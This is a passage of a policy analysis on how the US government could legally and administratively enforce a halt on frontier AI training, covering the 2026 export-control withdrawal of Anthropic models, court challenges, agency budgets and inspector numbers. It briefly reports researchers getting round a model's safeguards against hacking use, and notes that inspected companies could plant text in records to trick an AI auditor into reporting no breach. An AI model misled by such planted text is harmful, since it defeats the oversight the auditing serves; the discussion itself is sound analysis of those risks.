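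This power does not apply when American staff train a model in Ohio and nobody abroad receives anything. The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same limit. Export law also generally excludes software that its makers have published without restrictions, so it is poorly suited to controlling open-weight models.

The deemed-export rule could still disrupt domestic training, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. If BIS required a licence to release a model's parameters to these researchers, the company would have to take them off the project or wait for permission. It could continue the project with citizens and permanent residents.

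The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president wide control over transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury has used the act to restrict cloud services to Russia. But the act's Berman Amendment forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Government lawyers might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders bring its domestic training under the act, but a recent ruling weakens that argument. According to Oyez, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the president had imposed under the act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026.

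### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, adding safeguards to stop ordinary users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Amazon security researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

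The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He described the flaw as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts unclear.

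At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

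Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). But the letter contained no technical details, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence.

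To issue the order, officials needed only the names of two models, the name of the company that ran them and a reason for concern. They didn't need to know how much compute Anthropic had used, where its chips were or what it was training next. Nor did anyone have to search a building, because Anthropic ran the models through services it controlled and could switch them off itself.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, thought officials should have known more. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the bodies that took part. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. Emerging-technology controls normally require public notice and consultation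 between agencies, and the members asked whether Lutnick had skipped both.

Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign staff (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to Fortune (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. DW reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

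### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. Nolan reported that officials had found capabilities similar to those that led to the action against Anthropic, and that OpenAI had to split the release into restricted tiers. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

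Two weeks after Anthropic lost its best products overnight, a request from Lutnick was enough to get OpenAI's agreement without a letter, although OpenAI presented the arrangement as cooperation.

Neither intervention stopped any training. By the end of June, while officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI had begun reinforcement learning on the more capable research model that was later involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI never meant to release that model, so a control on releases gave the government no power over it. Anthropic's American staff could also have kept training a successor to Mythos 5 throughout the ban.

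The episode is good evidence that the government can get a named company to withdraw a named product within hours, provided the company hosts the product and obeys. A moratorium on training has no such product to name, because a company can keep the model to itself and the public won't notice if the work continues. Officials also can't send a letter to a developer they have never heard of.

### Whether access to a model is an export

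The legal basis was doubtful even for the limited aim of controlling access. Someone in Canada who sends a question to Fable 5 gets text back, and the model's parameters stay on the server. BIS's past advice on cloud computing and the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggested that existing law did not treat such remote use as an export.

The government could reply in two ways. Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology, because export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools. This would support blocking dangerous answers, but hardly a ban on all questions from foreigners. Officials could also argue that access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export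 rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, it dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled. Another administration could issue a similar order. An uncertain legal theory can work for a few weeks if the target prefers negotiating to suing, but a moratorium has to last longer.

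### The unpublished testing framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, has sued for information about the framework.

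Critics on the left and right describe the result as licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said much the same on 26 June. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points to the threat of immediate export controls behind the request for cooperation. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has made that threat openly (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

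*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026, in Lawfare) lists three things outsiders still don't know: which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. All three would matter in a moratorium. A developer can't obey a limit it hasn't seen, and a start-up may not know whom to ask. If American companies aren't allowed to show their models to foreign testers, other countries will find it harder to check that the United States is complying with an international halt.

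Secrecy would also make the framework hard to enforce in court. Under federal law, an agency generally cannot penalise people for breaking a rule it was required to publish but didn't, unless they actually knew about it. The government may have good reason to keep particular hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass them. It could still publish the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the appeal process.

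### The attempt to survey bitcoin miners

A moratorium would probably begin with an emergency census of data centres. The government's last attempt at a similar survey failed within weeks. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, set out to survey how much electricity bitcoin miners were using. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to publish such a survey for comment and get approval from the White House budget office. EIA asked for emergency approval on 24 January, and the budget office gave it within days.

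The EIA argued that the rising price of bitcoin would encourage more mining, and that a cold snap was already straining the electricity grid. The survey was compulsory, and answers were due on 23 February and every month after that. On 22 February the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. According to Baker McKenzie (2024), they replied that miners are among the first customers to switch off in a cold snap. The council's president called the survey a misuse of emergency powers "to attack a legitimate industry for political purposes" (Disruption Banking (2024)).

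The judge granted a temporary restraining order the next day, when the first answers were due. The order stopped EIA from making the council's members respond and required it to lock away any answers it already had from them. The miners faced costs they could never recover, possible prosecution and the disclosure of business secrets, according to the summary of the ruling in Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy* (2024). The judge also thought EIA's case for an emergency fell "far short". EIA cancelled the emergency survey three days later and agreed on 1 March to destroy all the data. A replacement survey would have needed 60 days for comments and could have taken more than a year, Data Center Dynamics reported.

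EIA lost because it bypassed the normal procedure without showing that following it would cause harm. The court did not bar the government from ever counting mining machines. Officials planning a data-centre census would have a better case if Congress had just declared a national halt, but they would still need evidence that waiting would let specific dangerous training continue. A general statement that AI is moving fast would probably not be enough, just as EIA's point about the price of bitcoin was not.

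They could avoid most of the problem by preparing early. An agency can write the questions, take comments and get ordinary approval, which can last up to three years, before any halt. The emergency procedure also covers cases where the normal timetable would make an agency miss a statutory deadline, so Congress could write a date for the census into the law. It could also exempt the census altogether. Congress should also promise confidentiality, since the miners' fear for their business secrets helped persuade the judge.

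A halt that binds six or seven named developers might avoid this procedure, because the act applies only when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. But regulators presume that a survey of most of an industry meets that threshold, and a census of every large data centre certainly would.

The most serious lesson for a moratorium comes from the destruction of the data. If a court ordered the opening inventory destroyed, officials could not reconstruct it later, because owners would have had months to move or sell chips. Congress could require courts to seal disputed answers until the case ends instead of ordering them destroyed, which would protect the companies' secrets and preserve the evidence.

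### Constitutional and statutory challenges

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, written in response to the 2023 open letter, warned that no federal or state body had clear authority to impose a moratorium and that companies would challenge one immediately. Both points still hold. If an agency tried to impose a general halt under an old statute, developers would invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Legion made that argument in June. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine in the tariff ruling.

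A new statute answers this objection if it names the activity, the threshold and the agency. Brookings notes that Congress's power over commerce has limits, but they are unlikely to exempt a training run that costs millions of dollars and uses chips from Taiwan. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to ban even cannabis grown at home for personal use under that power.

Free speech is a harder question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court held that source code was protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but did not extend this to object code. The court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training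 algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which instruct a machine. In the paper's view, the amendment also protects text people produce with a model, as an amplified form of their own speech.

Developers could therefore argue that a ban on training suppresses everything their users would have said with the new model. Brookings adds a good but untested argument that a company has a right to train on data it obtained lawfully. The government's best reply is that a limit on total FLOP applies regardless of a model's output. Courts usually judge such content-neutral rules more leniently, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok on that basis. A moratorium that covered only models whose output expressed certain opinions would almost certainly fail in court.

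Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a requirement that developers get approval before training or releasing a model, even if models count as speech, because the approval process can include deadlines and appeals. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends including these protections in any licensing of model weights without waiting for courts to settle the question. Open-weight models may need special care because publishing a file looks more like speech than running a cluster does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them.

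Restrictions on research would face the most legal difficulty. The draft treaty discussed earlier would limit research into more efficient algorithms, so a government would have to stop people from publishing some results. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The closest precedent is the secrecy of nuclear weapons research under the Atomic Energy Act. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A ban on large training runs would avoid most of this problem, although it would become less effective as algorithms improved.

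Companies would also claim compensation for idle chips. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. That ruling supports a temporary halt more than a permanent one. Inspectors would need a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. For routine safety inspections, though, judges can issue one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence against that owner.

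Criminal penalties require clear definitions. The Sanders-Casar ban on models with any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence is therefore easier to challenge as vague than the bill's compute limit.

A judge could make even a good statute useless for months by suspending it during a legal challenge. The bitcoin miners got their order in one day, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Congress could send all challenges to a single appeals court with a short deadline, as it did in the TikTok law. Mark and Scher worry more about delay at the agency, because ordinary rule-making may be too slow to keep up with AI. The statute could set the first limits itself and let the agency adjust them later.

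### Punishing a disfavoured company

The June export order came during a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

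This suggests retaliation, but the limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence that retaliation was not the only motive, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. Some observers also thought Anthropic had invited the order by promoting Mythos as too dangerous to release. Even so, the administration threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while it only made a request to OpenAI. Without published test results, nobody outside the government can tell whether this difference in treatment reflected a difference in risk.

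A moratorium would create more opportunities for abuse. An official could audit a company they dislike every week, leak its training plans, or approve a rival's exemption first. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting early access to a powerful model before an election while the other waits. It also raises the possibility that a president could delay a company that competes with one his family has invested in.

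Rasser proposes a statutory review agency whose leaders would serve fixed terms. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency issued a written finding within 30 days, with independent validation and court review. Less serious problems would bring milder remedies, such as a patch or narrower access. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Congress could apply the same safeguards to an order to stop training, but the agency would need access to the company's logs before the 72 hours began.

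Companies named in a law could challenge it as a bill of attainder. The Constitution forbids such bills, which punish particular people or firms without a trial. In 2018 an appeals court rejected such a challenge by Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company whose products Congress had banned from federal computers, ruling that the ban served to prevent harm. The government could make a similar defence of a halt that bound every leading developer on the same terms, but not of one that bound only the president's critics. A compute threshold leaves officials less room for favouritism than a list of names, but they still choose whom to inspect. The law could require them to pick most sites at random and to record their reasons for choosing the rest.

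## The agencies, staff and money required

A law can require officials to inspect sites chosen at random, but the government needs staff to carry out the inspections. No American agency exists to enforce a moratorium, though several do similar work for other purposes.

| Job | Closest US body now | Its total staff and annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of chips and training runs | BIS, which keeps export licence records | 585 positions in 2024; $235 million in 2026 |
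| Checking customers | FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit | About 300; $190 million in 2024 |
| Testing models | CAISI | Perhaps 30 to 45; $15 million in 2026 |
| Inspecting sites | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,900; $940 million in 2024 |
| Investigating violations | BIS's enforcement unit | 299 positions; $122 million in 2026 |
| Deciding exemptions and appeals | BIS's licensing staff | Part of the BIS total |

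### The Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS would probably keep the chip registry and look for missing chips, but it is already short of people. Kessler (2026), the head of the bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The bureau had only 25 enforcement officials abroad. That may be double the number a year earlier, when Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers overseas. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, written when the enforcement unit had 247 staff, found that it had offices in only 12 American cities.

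For 2027 Kessler asked for $301 million for enforcement, to fund 669 positions, 65 of them overseas. The request for the whole bureau was $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee included the full $450 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, but Congress may still appropriate less. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and Congress gave it $235 million.

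All these positions are for BIS's existing duties, and the November rule on remote access has since added to the work. Enforcing a moratorium would take more staff, but it is hard to say how many, partly because BIS has never properly worked out how many it needs now. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

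Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But that income is unpredictable, since a single recent settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, came to $252 million, and there would be no fines if everyone obeyed a moratorium.

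A yearly registration fee would provide steadier funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. If the United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents, a fee of $25 on each would raise $300 million a year. The fee would be a small fraction of a chip's price, so it would place little burden on owners.

### CAISI and its European counterparts

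CAISI received up to $10 million from Congress for 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people at most, and fewer if it also had to cover computing and contractors.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable this year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor left within months. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency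 officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that politics will affect its findings.

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI, also without regulatory powers. ABC News puts CAISI's regular appropriation at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which also counts CAISI's loan, puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's and the British staff at more than three times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Funding may not fully explain that difference, because in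 June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them fund research or promote the use of AI. Its advantage is its legal power to compel companies to answer its questions.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. Fist and colleagues give the matching staff number as 184. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $351,000 each. The rest follows from its other assumptions:

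184 × $351,000 ≈ $64.6 million

plus 10 per cent for other overheads ≈ $71.1 million

plus 10 per cent for contractors and 8 per cent for compute ≈ $83.9 million

The compute share is about $5.7 million, enough to rent about 325 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. That would pay for a lot of testing. But officials would have to use the developer's own cluster to check a frontier training run by repeating part of it.

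Fist and colleagues call this budget "a minimum bar" and expect that responding to automated AI research would take far more. It is too small for a moratorium, because the 184 people would test models, write standards and follow foreign developments, and none would keep a chip registry or inspect data centres.

Congress is considering much less. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. President Trump requested $27 million in his 2027 budget, about what IFP thinks a "limited" CAISI would cost. The House spending bill that would nearly double BIS's budget would also cut that of CAISI's parent institute by almost 30 per cent.

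### A review office or a new department

In December 2024 five U.S. senators from both parties introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with an authorised budget of $50 million. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the civil service's pay and hiring rules. Eight other agencies, including BIS and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

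Owners of data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations per second would have reported each site's location and owner. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have checked the identity and beneficial owners of foreign customers. Developers would have tested models trained with more than 10^26 operations before releasing them, and the office would have had 90 days to review the results. It could have blocked a release because of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A developer could have asked for another 90-day review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary. Releasing a blocked model would have been punishable by up to ten years in prison.

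Even fully staffed, the office could not have enforced a moratorium. It could have blocked only a model's release, so a developer could have kept training the model and using it internally. The data-centre reports would have left out chips and tenants, and the customer checks would not have covered Americans. The bill lapsed within weeks, but its hiring rules and appeal deadlines would be worth copying.

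The AI department in the Sanders-Casar bill would have cabinet rank and a scientific advisory board, and it would need to do most of the jobs in the table. A separate department would avoid a conflict with Commerce's main mission, economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department for that reason. But BIS and CAISI are already in Commerce, and a new department would have to take over their staff or compete with them for the same people.

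### How many inspectors

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a moratorium covers 500 sites and that a team of five spends three days at each of them four times a year. The number of inspectors needed is

inspectors = sites × visits × team size × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

The visits take 500 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 30,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 200 days a year in the field, the government needs 150 inspectors.

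Two hundred days a year in the field is optimistic. After weekends, holidays and leave, a federal employee works about 220 days a year, which would leave 20 for training, travel and writing reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency has roughly 280 nuclear inspectors, who together spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, or 50 each. American data-centre inspectors wouldn't have to travel nearly as far, so 100 days each seems a reasonable guess.

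| What the inspectors cover | Person-days a year | Inspectors at 200 field days | Inspectors at 100 field days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 largest sites, four visits | 3,000 | 15 | 30 |
| 50 largest sites four times, the other 450 once | 9,750 | 49 | 98 |
| 500 sites, four visits | 30,000 | 150 | 300 |
| 5,000 small clusters, one day, two people, once | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |

Three hundred inspectors would match the size of BIS's entire enforcement unit. At that unit's average cost of about $410,000 a position, they would cost about $120 million a year.

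Covering only the 50 largest sites would cut the number by nine-tenths. That would suit a halt that bound a few named developers, but under a general ban, anyone who wanted to break the law would rent chips at a smaller site, knowing it would not be inspected. Visiting the other 450 sites once a year, at short notice, would take 68 more inspectors and remove most of that certainty. Very large sites need not take much longer to check than small ones, because a random sample of 150 chips is about as informative at either.

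Enforcement would also need staff other than inspectors. Keeping six auditors inside each of seven leading developers would take 42 people, about as many as CAISI can afford now. If hospitals, carmakers and universities made 1,000 applications for exemptions a year, and each took one person ten working days, the agency would need 45 people to decide them and different people to hear the appeals.

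### Private auditors

The government could leave some of this work to private firms. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, although Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Private auditors can pay more than the government and recruit faster.

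Aviation illustrates the risk of relying on companies' staff to check their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all of that work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. By then, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after the agency delegated much of that model's certification to Boeing staff.

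An outside audit firm is more independent than a company's own employees, but it still has reason to please a client that can replace it. The agency should therefore choose each company's auditor and pay the bill from registration fees. It should also repeat some inspections without warning. If private firms did all 30,000 person-days in the example and officials repeated a tenth of them, the government would need about 30 inspectors of its own. Officials should take over whenever an auditor suspects a crime.

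### Limits that money does not remove

Pay is the easiest limit to fix, because Congress can waive the usual salary scales, as S. 5616 would have done for 50 people. The $195,200 salary IFP cites is the top of the ordinary federal scale, and experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. The House bill on CAISI would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire, though Obernolte tried to remove the cap. Most inspectors would not need that level of expertise, since a good technician can count chips and compare serial numbers. The agency would need perhaps several dozen people who can read training code and recognise a disguised training run.

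Security clearances shrink the pool of candidates further. Anyone who works with intelligence about hidden clusters would need one, and the government normally grants them only to citizens. In its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, IFP noted that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Some have become citizens, but many could not do classified work at any salary. The agency could reserve clearances for staff who handle intelligence and let uncleared staff test models or check ordinary company records.

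Even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how AI chips are used, according to Fist and colleagues. Governments could train more with larger budgets, but at first several governments and companies would be competing to hire the same few dozen people.

The people who best understand frontier training have usually worked for a frontier developer, and many own its shares. Federal law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances, so these experts would have to sell their shares or stay out of cases involving their old employer. Some would also hope to return to the industry, which might tempt them to treat it leniently. A two-year ban on joining a regulated company after leaving government would reduce that temptation but put off some applicants. An administration may also distrust an expert simply for having worked at a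 company it dislikes, as Burns's removal suggests.

Fist and colleagues want CAISI to sign contracts with the developers, including subsidies for the computing power their safety teams use. These contracts might improve safety research, but the people who award the money should not also decide whether a company has broken the law.

The government depends on companies for knowledge as well as staff. CAISI's testing agreements, such as those in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, are voluntary. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the agency that defends critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to it. A legal right to see models and logs would do more to reduce this dependence than a larger budget.

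Agencies can also pool their expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. A halt might make recruitment easier, since researchers whose main work had become illegal would be looking for other jobs.

### How far AI tools could help

AI could take over much of the desk work. It could match serial numbers across millions of records, add up a customer's chip-hours under different names and search scheduling logs for jobs that look like training. It could also run most routine model tests. If less paperwork let each inspector spend 150 days in the field instead of 100, the 500-site example would need 200 inspectors instead of 300. Inspectors would still have to enter the buildings, open the racks and interview the engineers.

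Even accurate software produces some false alarms, which staff must check. If a registry held ten million chips and the software wrongly flagged one entry in a thousand, staff would have 10,000 false alarms to clear. At half a day each, that would occupy about 23 people for a year.

Fist and colleagues describe a more ambitious use, in which an AI system trusted by both sides reads a company's or a rival state's confidential records, reports only whether they show a breach of the rules, and then wipes its memory. Fewer people would see trade secrets this way. But the inspected party could plant text in its records that tricks the system into reporting no breach, and Fist and colleagues expect a constant contest between such tricks and the defences against them.

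The best models would probably also come from the companies under inspection. An agency could compare answers from several developers' models and plant fake violations in the records to measure how many each model misses. It should still have people check a random share of the files that the models don't flag.

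## How long the capacity would take to build

People who have thought about enforcing a halt disagree widely about how long preparation would take. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could make American companies pace frontier development with "essentially no further preparation". The same month, Fist and colleagues wrote that their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without preparation.

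### Which halt each estimate describes

The AI Futures Project's claim applies best to its simplest option, a rule requiring a few named companies to use all their working compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would have one thing to check, and companies would be unlikely to tamper with the hardware in their own data centres. The group expects its ceiling on risk to take longer to set up. It also says preparation would make any kind of pacing cheaper and more effective.

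Fist and colleagues propose a more selective approach, in which the government would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This requires agreed thresholds, an agency able to measure models against them, and technology that lets rival governments check each other's chips without seeing trade secrets. They warn that pacing this research could become "a euphemism for pausing it" without better verification technology.

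The two groups therefore largely agree that an unprepared government could order a blunt stop. The AI Futures Project counts that as success, at least for a while, but Fist and colleagues want to avoid it. Both also expect an international halt to require more than that. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States and China had to stop at short notice, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because neither could quickly prove what its chips were doing.

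The 2023 open letter drew a similar objection, that nobody could monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it. That objection concerned an agreement among many countries and international companies, where it still holds. It is weaker against an order to six or seven American companies.

The sources also disagree about some facts. The AI Futures Project assumes that the federal government has the authority it needs, though it notes that some of the project's proposals may require Congress to act. Since no existing law clearly allows officials to stop domestic training, the "little setup time" the project expects would begin only after Congress passed a law or the companies agreed to stop. Fist and colleagues are more pessimistic about the government's staff. CAISI's budget would barely cover auditors for seven companies, which supports their view.

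### The draft treaty's timetable

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed published sequence for finding existing chips. Their draft treaty would require the largest clusters to be registered on the first day and the smallest within two years.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registering it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, by the treaty's figures | Time at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier |
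|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 29 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 9.5 months |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 5 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first complete a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues appear to have worked backwards from that time, so the deadlines show how fast officials would have to act, but they are not evidence that officials could act that fast. At the lower chip speed in the last column, officials would have about two and a half times as long.

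Scher and colleagues also assume that governments prepare before the treaty takes effect. By then, each government is already monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, has trained its staff and has prepared buildings to receive chips from smaller sites. On day 1, governments would send officials to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips, and would monitor the sites by aircraft or satellite. Sending five people to each of the 50 largest American sites would take 250 people, nearly as many as work in BIS's entire enforcement unit.

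By day 10, officials would be going through server makers' sales records and interviewing people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into monitored buildings, and foreign inspectors would accompany the major transfers. This order makes sense because a few sites hold most of the chips, so the government would account for most of the computing power long before it found most of the clusters.

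Article V of the treaty gives each country 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. The appendix's deadline is more believable, because a cluster of 16 chips fits in two servers and satellites and electricity meters would not reveal it.

Scher (2025), one of the treaty's drafters, expressed similar doubts in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave while the treaty was still in draft. He said that large data centres should be easy to find, partly because companies like to announce them, but he was unsure whether governments could find the smaller ones. He described methods for checking what chips are doing as early-stage research.

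### What happened to earlier registers

The United States has built two large registers from nothing in the past dozen years, one of drone owners and one of the people who own companies. The table compares them with two schemes for AI developers.

| Scheme | Start | First working version | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone registry | Announced 19 October 2015 | Opened 21 December 2015 | 2 months |
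| Company-ownership register | Enacted 1 January 2021 | Opened 1 January 2024 | 3 years |
| US reports on large models | Ordered 30 October 2023 | First compulsory reports, early 2024 | About 3 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force 1 August 2024 | First formal requests for information, 24 August 2026 | Nearly 25 months |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted its drone registry open before people received drones for Christmas. A task force of industry and government representatives agreed on the outline within a month, and the FAA then issued the rule without first asking for comments. Owners filled in a short web form and paid five dollars. People who already had drones had two months to register, and nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first 30 days.

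The FAA could move this quickly because it asked for very little. Hobbyists gave a name and address and received one number to put on all their drones, so the registry listed owners but not aircraft. Anyone who ignored the rule was missing from the registry, and the FAA had no complete sales records to check it against.

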